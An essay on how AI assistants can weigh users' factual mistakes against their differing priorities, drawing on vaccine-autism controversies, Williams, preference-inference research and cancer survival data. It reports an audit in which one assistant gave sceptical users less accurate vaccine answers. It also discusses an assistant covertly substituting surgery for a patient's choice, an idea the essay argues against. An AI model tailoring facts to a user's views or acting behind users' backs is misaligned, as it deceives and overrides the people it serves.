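A uniform standard can still be a bad one. An assistant that believed only large clinical trials would unfairly dismiss cheap remedies that no company has paid to test, even if it treated all users alike. Equal treatment is also in some tension with the argument from inductive risk, which implies that the assistant should speak up on weaker evidence when a user has more to lose. The two are compatible if the assistant gives every user the same estimate of whether a remedy works and lets only what they stand to lose affect how readily it raises the subject,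 so that their politics affects neither the estimate nor the decision to speak up.

### Measuring expert agreement

All these replies assume that the assistant can tell how strong the evidence is. Rawls's rule allows citizens to appeal to uncontroversial science but does not specify how to recognise it. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, proposes a test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). Roughly, we can treat a claim as an established fact if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would call it one and their community is large, international and diverse. Scientists have much to gain by exposing one another's mistakes, so such wide agreement is unlikely unless the evidence is overwhelming.

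A non-expert could apply this test without evaluating the science, but it requires somebody to count opinions, and for most claims nobody has. In June 2023, Vickers and his colleagues tested a quick way to do this. They asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries how far they agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The one-question survey was meant to take ten seconds, and 6,807 scientists, about a third, replied.

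The survey showed that researchers could poll many scientists quickly and repeat the poll as opinion changed. However, it invited scientists from many fields, most of whom don't study viruses. The choice of experts can decide whether a claim passes. In a 2021 survey of Earth scientists by Krista Myers and colleagues, agreement that human activity was causing global warming ranged from 91 to 100 per cent across groups and generally rose with expertise. If the test were 95 per cent agreement, the claim would pass among leading climate researchers but fail in the broadest group.

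The 95 per cent threshold also reflects a decision about risk. A lower threshold would let assistants correct more mistakes but would make them overconfident more often. Near the threshold, an assistant can soften the effect by describing the agreement accurately, for instance by saying that nearly all specialists accept a claim but a few dispute it. It also shouldn't present 95 per cent agreement as a 95 per cent chance of being right, since experts who rely on the same studies could all be wrong.

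### Cumbrian sheep farmers

Experts can agree about a general fact and be wrong about a particular place. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In June, the government stopped farmers there from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and its scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. They assumed the soil would soon bind the caesium so that grass couldn't absorb it. This happens in clay soils, but in the acid, peaty soils of the hills, plants could still absorb the caesium. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

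The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and reported what they knew in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with a clay mineral to test whether it would reduce the contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials also advised keeping lambs on the less contaminated valley grass, but the farmers knew this would use up grass they needed later in the year.

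The farmers had no special knowledge of radioactivity, but they knew how their sheep behaved and how much grass they had, and the official plan depended on both. Even a diverse survey of scientists would have left them out. An assistant advising one of them in 1986 would have done well to say that caesium becomes locked up *in clay soils*, and then ask what kind of soil the hills had.

People can know a situation closely without knowing what caused it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention notes on its web page about vaccines and autism that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a role. These parents know their children far better than any scientist. But signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive vaccines, so some children would show them soon after a vaccination even if vaccines had no effect. Researchers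 have to compare large numbers of children to find out whether vaccines make a difference.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Researchers have made such comparisons many times. A Danish study described by The Atlanta Voice followed more than 650,000 children and found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries.

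The CDC used to report the same conclusion. In *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), it told parents that nobody had found a link between any vaccine ingredient and autism. It changed the page on 19 November 2025, under a health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long promoted the idea of a link. The CDC now says the evidence does not support the statement "vaccines do not cause autism", arguing that research has "not ruled out" a link with infant vaccines. It also alleges that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link, and that federal agencies used the old wording "to prevent vaccine hesitancy".

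Speaking to CBS News, Kennedy's department defended the change as a matter of transparency. Medical and patient groups still called the link an "outdated, disproven idea" in AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). For a time, the CDC contradicted itself by still telling parents on another page that studies showed no relationship (Patient Care Online, 2025).

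In its new text, the CDC is right that researchers have studied MMR more thoroughly than some other infant vaccines. The agency acknowledges that major reviews found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism. For vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it cites a 2012 review that found too little evidence to accept or reject a causal link. An assistant can truthfully report this difference, but a shortage of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism.

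The larger problem is the standard of proof. In *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (Goodman, 2025), Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation calls the agency's wording a common tactic for casting doubt on vaccines. No study can rule out every possible effect, although a large one can show that any effect must be very small. Rudner's case for caution when mistakes are serious does not by itself support demanding near certainty, because it counts the harm of both mistakes, and parents who wrongly avoid vaccines leave their children exposed to measles and whooping cough.

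The agency is also much less demanding about evidence on the other side. It points out that autism diagnoses rose along with the number of vaccines given to infants, though it concedes that correlation doesn't prove causation. In July 2026, the agency was still citing a hepatitis B vaccine study that the publisher had retracted in May, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

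Politicians have openly bargained over the page. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk and a note saying it had agreed to keep it with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor who supports vaccination. In July 2026, while the government was seeking his vote for a new CDC director, the agency added that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports that Cassidy welcomed the edit as a "sign of good faith", although the sentence about not ruling out a link remained. A week later he voted for the nominee but told reporters that any claim of a link was wrong, according to Owermohle's *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*.

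On 10 August, President Trump ordered the government to recommend fewer childhood vaccines. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, report that he publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism, while Kennedy's research had still found no evidence of a link. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that by then many paediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for information.

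The new wording can affect what people believe. In an experiment described in CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the psychologist Robert Böhm and colleagues divided 2,989 American adults into groups that read the old wording, the new wording or neither. Those who read the new wording judged vaccines to be riskier, were less inclined to get recommended vaccinations, and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar regardless of their politics.

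### How AI assistants have answered questions about vaccines

Before the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, the agency's position matched the scientific consensus, so an assistant could repeat both. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, as answering that no credible scientific evidence linked vaccines to autism. The change created a problem for any assistant that treats government health sites as reliable by default, because its answer could have reversed overnight without any new research.

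The best recent evidence of how assistants respond comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), which tested six systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed an attitude in small talk, asked the system for its view and then pressed it twice for a direct answer. One set of conversations was about vaccine safety, with users who ranged from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting of the evidence. An AI judge scored 5,400 answers on a scale from 0 (anti-vaccine position) to 10 (scientific consensus).

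Five of the systems kept to the evidence whoever was asking. The exception was xAI's Grok, whose accuracy scores averaged 6.98 for users who had revealed no attitude, 5.21 for strong sceptics and 3.71 for moderate sceptics. Oddly, the moderate sceptics got the least accurate answers, and Timoneda relied on a single AI judge for these scores. Still, the gap between sceptics and other users is large, and an equal standard of evidence is supposed to prevent such gaps.

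Timoneda asked about vaccine safety in general and didn't compare answers from before and after November 2025, so we can't tell from his results whether the CDC's new page influenced any system. The results do show that most developers have built assistants that can maintain a position on vaccines when users challenge it.

### Disputes about evidence and disputes made by politics

An official body's view should count towards making a fact contested only if the body reached that view by assessing the evidence. Otherwise, any government could make a fact contested by editing a web page.

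Experts disagree, for example, about when and how often women should be screened for breast cancer. In 2024, a US government panel recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40. The American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening from 45, with the option of starting at 40. Both consider how many deaths screening prevents at each age and how many women have unnecessary biopsies because of it. Informed people can weigh those outcomes differently, so an assistant should explain the disagreement to a 41-year-old woman and help her decide which outcome matters more to her.

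The dispute over the CDC's page looks different in several ways that anyone can check. No major new study prompted the agency to change its position. It demanded much stronger evidence against a link than for one, and kept citing a study after its retraction. It negotiated the wording with a senator whose vote the government needed. Studies in several countries, with different governments and health systems, support the position it abandoned.

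These checks matter because "political" is an easy accusation to make, and supporters of the new page could make it against the American Academy of Pediatrics. Political motives also don't make a claim false, and a politically appointed official may be right when most experts are wrong. An assistant should therefore look at how each body handled the evidence, and be just as willing to fault a body whose conclusions its developer likes. If the CDC later published a large, well-designed study that found a link, the assistant would have to take it seriously, whoever was health secretary.

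Suppose a mother who wants her son to be healthy asks an assistant to help her plan a vaccination schedule without MMR, because she has read on the CDC's site that vaccines may cause autism. The assistant can tell her that large studies have found no link between MMR and autism, and that skipping the vaccine would expose him to measles. It should also tell her that the CDC changed its page in November 2025, and that leading medical groups reject the new wording.

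She has already seen the page, so she may conclude that the assistant is hiding something if it doesn't mention the page's history. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* found that people online often treat a change in official guidance as proof that earlier statements were lies. Mentioning the history could make her more doubtful, but if the assistant explains what changed and which studies the medical groups rely on, she can check its answer for herself.

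## Whether a user's ends can be told apart from their beliefs about means

The man in Williams's example, who mistakes petrol for gin, clearly wants gin. Almost nobody wants to drink petrol, and one sniff of the glass would show him his mistake. Most users' aims are much less clear from their requests. A user who asks for help treating a tumour with herbs may have a false belief about herbs, or she may want something that herbs give her and an operation doesn't. An assistant that can't tell which could argue with her priorities while believing that it was correcting a fact, or it could respect a factual mistake as though it were a priority.

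### When the means is part of the end

Drinking from the right bottle causes the man to have what he wants. Williams points out in *Internal and external reasons* that actions can serve desires in other ways. Someone who wants entertainment may think about what would make for an entertaining evening and settle on a play. Watching the play is then the entertaining evening itself, not a cause of it. Williams calls such answers "constitutive solutions".

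An assistant that mistakes a constitutive means for a causal one will offer facts that are irrelevant to what the user wants. Suppose a woman wants to make her mother's seventieth birthday special and asks for a recipe for a three-tier cake. Baking the cake herself is part of what she wants to give. If the assistant tells her that a bakery would make a better cake for less than she will spend on tins and ingredients, it treats the baking as only a way to get a good dessert. She might be grateful for the information if a good dessert were all she wanted.

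One rough test of whether someone wants to do something only as a means is to imagine that they got the result another way. A man whose headache goes away on its own no longer needs the aspirin, but a daughter who finds a perfect cake on the doorstep may still want to bake one.

People can make factual mistakes about constitutive means too. A woman who wants to recover naturally may choose a capsule because she thinks the drug in it comes from a plant, when it is synthesised in a factory. Telling her so serves her end. But if she knows this and still calls the capsule natural because the same molecule occurs in willow bark, the assistant has no factual mistake to correct and could only propose a different idea of what "natural" means.

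Williams also describes people deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more to them. He adds that they can do this even if there is no single good that both desires provide in different amounts. The woman may not decide how much a natural recovery matters to her, compared with a quick one, until somebody asks.

### Critics of paternalism about means

Policymakers face a similar problem when they try to help people reach their own goals. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein compares nudges to GPS devices, which help people get where they want to go. He and the economist Richard Thaler want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Philosophers call this means paternalism because it is supposed to interfere only with how people pursue their ends.

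A GPS device can separate a driver's goal from their beliefs about the route because the driver types in a destination. A canteen manager who puts the fruit at the front and the cakes at the back has no such instruction and has to assume that diners care more about health than about cake. *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018) argues that it is hard to say whether smoking or overeating is irrational, but that Thaler and Sunstein don't take the true preferences of smokers and overeaters seriously. On this view, defenders of such nudges have to appeal to prudence instead, and the result will often be paternalism about ends, because many of the people concerned don't give prudence that much weight.

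Some people probably also have no settled ranking of health and pleasure for the manager to respect. A woman may choose cake at lunch and say in a survey that evening that she prefers healthy food. The survey answer may be her true preference and the cake a lapse, or she may just have said what she thinks people ought to say. A differently worded question might have produced another answer.

These objections apply more strongly to nudges than to corrections. A nudge helps only if the planner has picked the right end, whereas a diner can use a fact for whatever end she has. Still, an assistant needs some idea of her ends to decide which facts to mention. If it adds a calorie count to every recipe, it assumes that she is watching her weight. Even the designers of a GPS device that always suggests the fastest route assume that no driver would prefer a scenic one.

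This problem arises with choices that a sensible person might make either way. It doesn't affect the petrol case, because no change of wording or layout would make the man want petrol.

### One choice that fits two people

Ruth and Ivan each have a tumour that a surgeon could remove, but each chooses a herbal remedy. Both correctly believe that surgery would give them an 80 per cent chance of being alive in five years. Ruth wants above all to survive, and wrongly thinks the herbs offer a 90 per cent chance. Ivan correctly puts the chance with herbs at 10 per cent, but he dreads hospitals and would give up a great deal to stay out of one. The table sets the value of survival at 100 for each of them and adds the value of avoiding hospital.

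| | Ruth | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of avoiding hospital | 5 | 90 |
| Believed chance of survival with herbs | 90% | 10% |
| Expected value of herbs, as each sees it | 90 + 5 = 95 | 10 + 90 = 100 |
| Expected value of surgery | 80 | 80 |
| Expected value of herbs at the true 10% | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 90 = 100 |

Both choose herbs, but if an assistant told them the true odds, only Ruth would change her mind.

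In general, let *p* be the chance of survival a patient expects from herbs, *s* the chance they expect from surgery, and *h* the value they put on avoiding hospital, as a fraction of the value of survival. They choose herbs if *p* + *h* is greater than *s*. An observer can therefore infer something about the sum of *p* and *h* from the choice, but not how much of it is belief and how much is preference. A third patient might have a *p* of 0.5 and an *h* of 0.4. Her choice rests partly on a mistaken belief and partly on an aversion to hospitals, and she would switch to surgery if she learned the truth, because 0.1 + 0.4 is less than 0.8. A fourth might be right about the herbs and wrong about the surgery.

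Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and beliefs together from their actions. Roughly, the probability of a goal and belief pair, given an action, is proportional to how probable the pair was beforehand multiplied by how probable it makes the action. Ruth's and Ivan's states of mind both make choosing herbs almost certain, so the choice doesn't help to tell them apart. If the assistant thought people like Ruth were three times as common as people like Ivan among patients with such tumours, it should still think so after seeing the choice. The researchers then simplify their calculation by assuming that the person is right about the world, which rules out Ruth altogether.

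Surveys of why people use alternative medicine could give the assistant better starting probabilities. It shouldn't assume that everyone who takes a remedy is confident in it. In *Specific Nutrient Intake Via Diet and/or Supplementation in Relation to Female Stress*, participants reported taking 107 supplements. They were unsure whether 42 were helping and thought six were not.

Beliefs are much easier to infer when the observer already knows what the person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Where they serve therefore reveals how they think each direction affects their chances. We can also assume what Williams's man wants, so his choice reveals what he believes. When the observer doesn't know what people want, experiments that change their circumstances can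 help. Telling Ruth and Ivan the true odds would be a small experiment of this kind, and what each of them did next would show which of them had been mistaken.

### Why more observation is not enough

An assistant couldn't work out what someone wants from their behaviour alone, however long it watched them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer that already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this behaviour into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all of the person's errors and biases. A planner and reward function are compatible with the behaviour, π, if *p*(*R*) = π.

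"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that every reward function is compatible with every possible pattern of behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. In Bernard Williams's example, a man mixes petrol with tonic and drinks it, believing the petrol is gin. His behaviour fits the theory that he wants gin and misreads bottles, but it also fits the theory that he wants petrol, or wants nothing at all.

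Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as an explanation can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
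- The person values exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person hates exactly what they do, and perfectly picks the worst action every time.

These explanations are simple because any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and they add almost nothing beyond that. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as the sensible explanation says they plan well. An observer that relied on simplicity couldn't rule out that Ruth wants to die and plans badly for it.

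The remaining step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a human must be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to say exactly how and when the person goes wrong. For example, how much people will pay for goods can change when they think about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

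People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. In practice, we could find out by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, although we would still be assuming a good deal about how people behave.

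An assistant trained on human writing has probably picked up many of these assumptions, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will misread most users. But its assumptions still matter, and they may not suit everyone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a developer assumes that everyone fears death far more than hospitals, its assistant will mistake Ivan for Ruth. Later work has not found a model of human error that removes the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that real human data differ observably from what the standard models produce.

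### Inferring a user's mistaken model

If a system does know what people want on some occasions, it can use those occasions to learn what they are wrong about. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method that does this for people controlling a machine. Their idea is that someone who steers badly may be steering well for a world that works differently. The method has four steps:

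1. Record what the user does on several training tasks whose goals the system knows.
2. Assume that the user mostly picks actions that would work well if the user's own model of the world, *T*, were true. In a situation *s*, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to e^*Q*(*s*,*a*), where *Q* is the total future reward that *T* predicts after *a*, with a bonus for keeping options open.
3. Search for the *T* that makes the recorded actions most probable.
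4. On a new task, use *T* to predict what the user expects their action to achieve, and carry out whichever action comes closest to achieving it in the real world.

In one simulation, the researchers scrambled a user's controls, so that the "left" button might move the user down. The method inferred what the user thought each button did, then moved the user in the intended direction. In another simulation, it correctly inferred that a simulated user was ignoring inertia.

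The method needs strong assumptions. The system must have an accurate model of the world and the user's goals on the training tasks. Reddy and colleagues write that it could in principle learn without known goals, but that this is usually too difficult in practice. The user's mistake must also stay the same throughout, and the user must act sensibly given that mistake. Even then, one training task isn't enough. If a user always tries to reach the same spot, all their actions are consistent with a belief that every button leads there. The researchers therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the user's model of the world is fairly close to the truth.

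They tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. Unassisted players crashed often and flew as though they underestimated gravity. The system inferred that they were playing as if the game were slower than it was, and translated their commands accordingly. With this assistance, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less.

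With assistance, players' average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Their agreement that they intuitively understood the game's physics also rose, from 4.58 to 6.00, although nobody had explained the physics to them. This sense of understanding was natural, because the assisted spacecraft behaved more as they expected, but it could easily mislead a player who had to fly without help.

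A landing game is also far simpler than a medical decision. The researchers described players' mistakes with at most seven numbers, and one of them, the game's speed, mattered much more than the rest. They trained the assistance for each player on earlier players' unassisted games, which worked because players made much the same mistake. Patients who choose herbs don't all make the same mistake, and some aren't mistaken at all.

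### Inferring goals and false beliefs with language models

Language models can make such inferences from ordinary conversation, without a mathematical model of the task. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to judge how likely an action is given a particular goal and belief, then combines these judgements using Bayes' rule. It instructs the model to assume that people act on their beliefs, and that actions which don't fit a person's belief are very unlikely unless the person is trying to hinder someone. These are the kind of normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, written in plain English.

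*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can also use what they infer. In one example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different software environment, so reinstalling it won't help. The researchers generated 390 such scenarios with a language model. Another model scores the answers.

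OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 24 for its solutions when the researchers only asked it to help, 37 when they told it to work out the user's beliefs and background first, and 68 when it could also read ten turns of conversation. With those ten turns, it scored between 63 and 75 for identifying the user's false belief, depending on the subject, but only 36 to 51 for describing the user, including their expertise and preferences. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an assistant may identify Ruth's mistake about herbs more reliably than Ivan's dread of hospitals.

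A second test, *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), contains 8,115 requests in which the user's chosen method rests on a misconception. For instance, a baker asks how to thicken icing that keeps sliding off her cupcakes, but it slides because the cakes are still warm. Among the real questions from programmers, the highest-rated human answers identified the misconception 79 per cent of the time. Five models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken, did so between 47 and 60 per cent of the time.

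Neither test measures whether a model would find a mistake where there is none, because Ruan and colleagues gave every user a false belief, and Yerukola and colleagues removed requests that a literal answer would serve better. This matters because developers may train assistants on similar examples, as Ruan and colleagues did with a small model, whose scores improved. An assistant trained only on users like Ruth might learn to see a misconception behind every unusual choice. A fairer test would include plenty of users like Ivan and penalise models for correcting them.

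### Substituting a better means or telling the user

Once a system has inferred a false belief, it can work around the belief or tell the person about it, and robotics researchers have built systems that do each. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) intervenes only when a false belief gets in the person's way. For example, when David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) works out which objects a person is wrong about, uses a language model to select those that matter for the task, and notifies the person. The second approach would help David more if he wanted another apple tomorrow, because he would know where to look.

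Assistants may end up offering a better method instead of correcting the user's belief, even if no one intends this. When Yerukola and colleagues told the models what each user was trying to achieve, the models emphasised a suitable method up to twice as often, but they got no better at identifying the misconception. The researchers suggest that a model that knows the goal can propose a way to reach it without considering why the user went wrong. Their scoring also counts a misconception as identified if the answer recommends the better method without mentioning the user's own. The answer "Let the cakes cool for an hour" would pass, although the baker might still blame the icing.

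Substitution also depends more on the system's guess about what the person wants. Suppose an assistant that manages appointments thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the patient is like Ruth and a 25 per cent chance that the patient is like Ivan. By the figures in the table, quietly booking surgery would gain 65 for Ruth and lose 20 for Ivan, an average gain of about 44. Telling the patient the true odds would gain 65 for Ruth if she believed them and lose nothing for Ivan, an average gain of about 49.

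If Ruth were less than 90 per cent likely to believe the assistant, however, going behind her back would be the better choice by this arithmetic. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion in an appendix, warning that a robot devoted to giving people what they want "would take control away from an irrational human". They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. Those ideas are the main reason to tell Ruth, even when she might not listen.

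Quiet substitution can also make the evidence about what people want unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and naively infer from the resulting sales that people like the products. Similarly, an assistant that steered Ivan into hospital might take his arrival as proof that he had wanted surgery all along.

Substitution is easiest to defend in cases like Lunar Lander, where the player's goal is obvious, little is at stake and there is no time for a conversation. A player can also agree to it in advance, as drivers do when they buy a car with power steering. Even there, the system could teach the player, using what it has learned about them. Reddy and colleagues mention earlier work by Anna Rafferty and others, who inferred students' false beliefs from their moves in educational games and used them to write personalised hints.

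Telling people what to do doesn't always teach them. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), alerts led people doing a time-critical task to click correctly, but they didn't report the right belief when the researchers asked afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell whether participants had forgotten it or the question had failed to bring it to mind. An assistant that wants Ruth to choose well next time should therefore give her the reason along with the recommendation.

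### "Would you still want this if it did not work?"

The simplest way to tell Ruth from Ivan is to ask each, "Would you still want the herbs if they didn't work?" Ruth would say no and Ivan would say yes. The question applies Williams's principle that a desire gives a person no reason for an action if they are wrong to think the action would help satisfy it. Asking also needs no mathematics and lets users mention ends that the assistant hadn't thought of.

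A yes-or-no answer is too crude for the patient who is partly mistaken and partly averse to hospitals, so the assistant could instead ask her, "How likely would it have to be that the herbs work before you'd choose them over the operation?" By the formula above, Ruth would answer 75 per cent and the third patient 40 per cent, while Ivan would take the herbs whatever the odds. Subtracting Ruth's or the third patient's answer from the 80 per cent they expect from surgery gives the value each places on avoiding hospital, whatever they believe about herbs. Real patients won't answer so precisely, but even from "pretty likely" the assistant could learn that the true odds matter to them.

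A "yes" can also rest on another false belief. Ivan may dread the operation because he expects to spend two weeks on a ward, although the surgeon would send him home the same evening. The assistant should ask what he wants to avoid before it concludes that he has made no mistake. The assistant should also be clear about what "work" means. If a user drinks a herbal tea because the ritual calms her, she may truthfully say that it works, even though it does nothing to her tumour.

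The most serious difficulty is that people adjust the reasons they give. Ruth may gather from the question that the herbs don't work, and she may not want to admit that she relied on them, so she might reply that she never liked hospitals anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values vary with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They conclude that an observer can't simply adopt a person's own assessment of how rational they are.

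An assistant can reduce the problem by asking an open question first, such as "What are you hoping the herbs will do?" If Ruth says she hopes they will cure her, she has stated her end before the assistant has questioned her choice. The assistant can then tell her how likely a cure is and ask whether that changes her mind.

If she now says that she cares more about staying out of hospital, she may be saving face, or she may have discovered something about herself. Williams expects reflection to change what people want, so her new answer may be true. The assistant can't reliably tell which it is. Because her life is at stake, it can reasonably mention once that she had hoped for a cure, and ask whether a shorter hospital stay would make a difference. If she still prefers the herbs, it should take her at her word, since she now knows the odds and is better placed than the assistant to say what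 she wants.

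## Alternative medicine: false beliefs and different priorities

Ruth and Ivan are imaginary, but some real cancer patients also choose herbs over an operation, and researchers have compared how long they live. Doctors call the same treatment "alternative" if patients use it instead of standard care and "complementary" if they use it alongside.

### Survival without standard treatment

Johnson, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival*, searched a large US cancer registry for people with breast, prostate, lung or bowel cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body, a stage at which doctors can often cure it. Among 1.68 million patients, they found 281 who had chosen alternative medicine and received no surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy or hormone therapy. They matched 280 of them with 560 similar patients who had standard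 treatment.

Among patients still alive at any given time, those who used alternative medicine were dying at about two and a half times the rate of the comparison group (hazard ratio 2.50, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.88 to 3.27). The hazard ratio was 5.68 for breast cancer, 4.57 for bowel cancer and 2.17 for lung cancer. The bowel cancer figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.66 to 12.61.

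Men with prostate cancer were an exception. The US National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death* reports that they survived as well without standard treatment as with it over about five years of follow-up, probably because many early prostate cancers grow so slowly that doctors can just monitor them. An assistant that quoted the overall ratio to one of these men would frighten him with a figure that doesn't apply to his disease.

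The study wasn't randomized, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But the patients who chose alternative medicine tended to be younger, healthier and richer, which would normally help them live longer. The registry also covers only the first treatment, so some of the 281 may have turned to standard care when their cancer grew. If so, the study probably understates the danger of never having standard care.

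In a separate 2018 study, Johnson and the same co-authors looked at patients who used complementary medicine along with at least some standard treatment. These patients also died at a higher rate. They had refused more of the treatments their doctors offered, which largely explained the difference. In a statement from Yale Cancer Center, Johnson said that complementary therapies seemed to be "either being marketed or understood to be effective cancer treatments". A patient who still sees doctors can therefore make a dangerous mistake about herbs, such as believing that they make radiotherapy unnecessary.

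*Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures from the same registry. The study followed 2.16 million American women diagnosed with breast cancer between 2011 and 2021, including some whose cancer had already spread. The last column of the table adjusts for age, stage, other illnesses, income and several other differences.

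| Treatment | Women | Alive after five years | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 2,106,665 | 85.4% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Standard and alternative | 568 | 81.2% | 1.45 |
| Alternative only | 273 | 60.1% | 3.67 |
| None | 49,713 | 47.8% | 3.53 |

After adjustment, women who used only alternative treatments died at about the same rate as women who had no treatment, as one would expect if the treatments had no effect on the cancer. Most of the women who relied on alternative medicine were still alive five years later, so an assistant shouldn't exaggerate the danger. A user who has read that alternative medicine means certain death may well know someone whose survival seems to disprove it.

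The women who combined the two kinds of treatment often went without radiotherapy. Among those with stage I cancer, 35 per cent had radiotherapy, compared with 62 per cent of women who used standard treatment only. Ayoade and colleagues couldn't separate the women who had every recommended treatment and added something else, so the ratio of 1.45 doesn't show that adding acupuncture or massage to full treatment harms anyone.

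Jeitler and Cramer (2026) make this objection in *When “CAM” is not CAM*. The registry counts only treatment by people without medical training, and only when a hospital happened to record it, which covers fewer than one patient in two thousand. In a national survey the paper cites, 35.3 per cent of adults with a recent cancer diagnosis used some complementary approach, but only 2.3 per cent used one to treat the cancer itself. Jeitler and Cramer also point out that the adjustment leaves out important features of the tumours, such as whether they respond to hormones, and that the stage was missing for more than a third of the women in each group.

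These criticisms weaken the exact ratios much more than the general conclusion. Jeitler and Cramer themselves think doctors are right to worry about patients who replace standard care. Researchers have also tested hormone therapy and radiotherapy for breast cancer in randomised trials, which give stronger evidence for standard treatment than any registry can. An assistant can therefore be confident that replacing effective treatment with herbs is dangerous, while admitting that nobody knows exactly how dangerous it would be for a particular patient.

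### Why people choose alternative medicine

The best-known survey of motives is John Astin's *Why Patients Use Alternative Medicine* (1998), a national study of American adults. The review *Justifications for using complementary and alternative medicine* reports that the survey linked the use of these treatments to their fit with people's values, beliefs and philosophical outlook on health and life. This seems to support deference, because an assistant that respects different ways of life should not argue with people's values.

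But Astin's phrase covers both values and beliefs, and some outlooks on health include claims about how the body works. *Comparing the Attitudes of Healthcare Professionals and Cancer Patients*, a 2025 study from Croatia, found that patients agreed much more strongly than physicians that an internal energy or life force maintains health. They also agreed more strongly that the body heals itself and that professionals only assist it. Someone who says "I trust my body to heal itself" may be describing the kind of person they want to be, or predicting what will happen to a tumour. Nurses gave almost the same answers as patients, so such beliefs don't simply come from a lack of contact with medicine.

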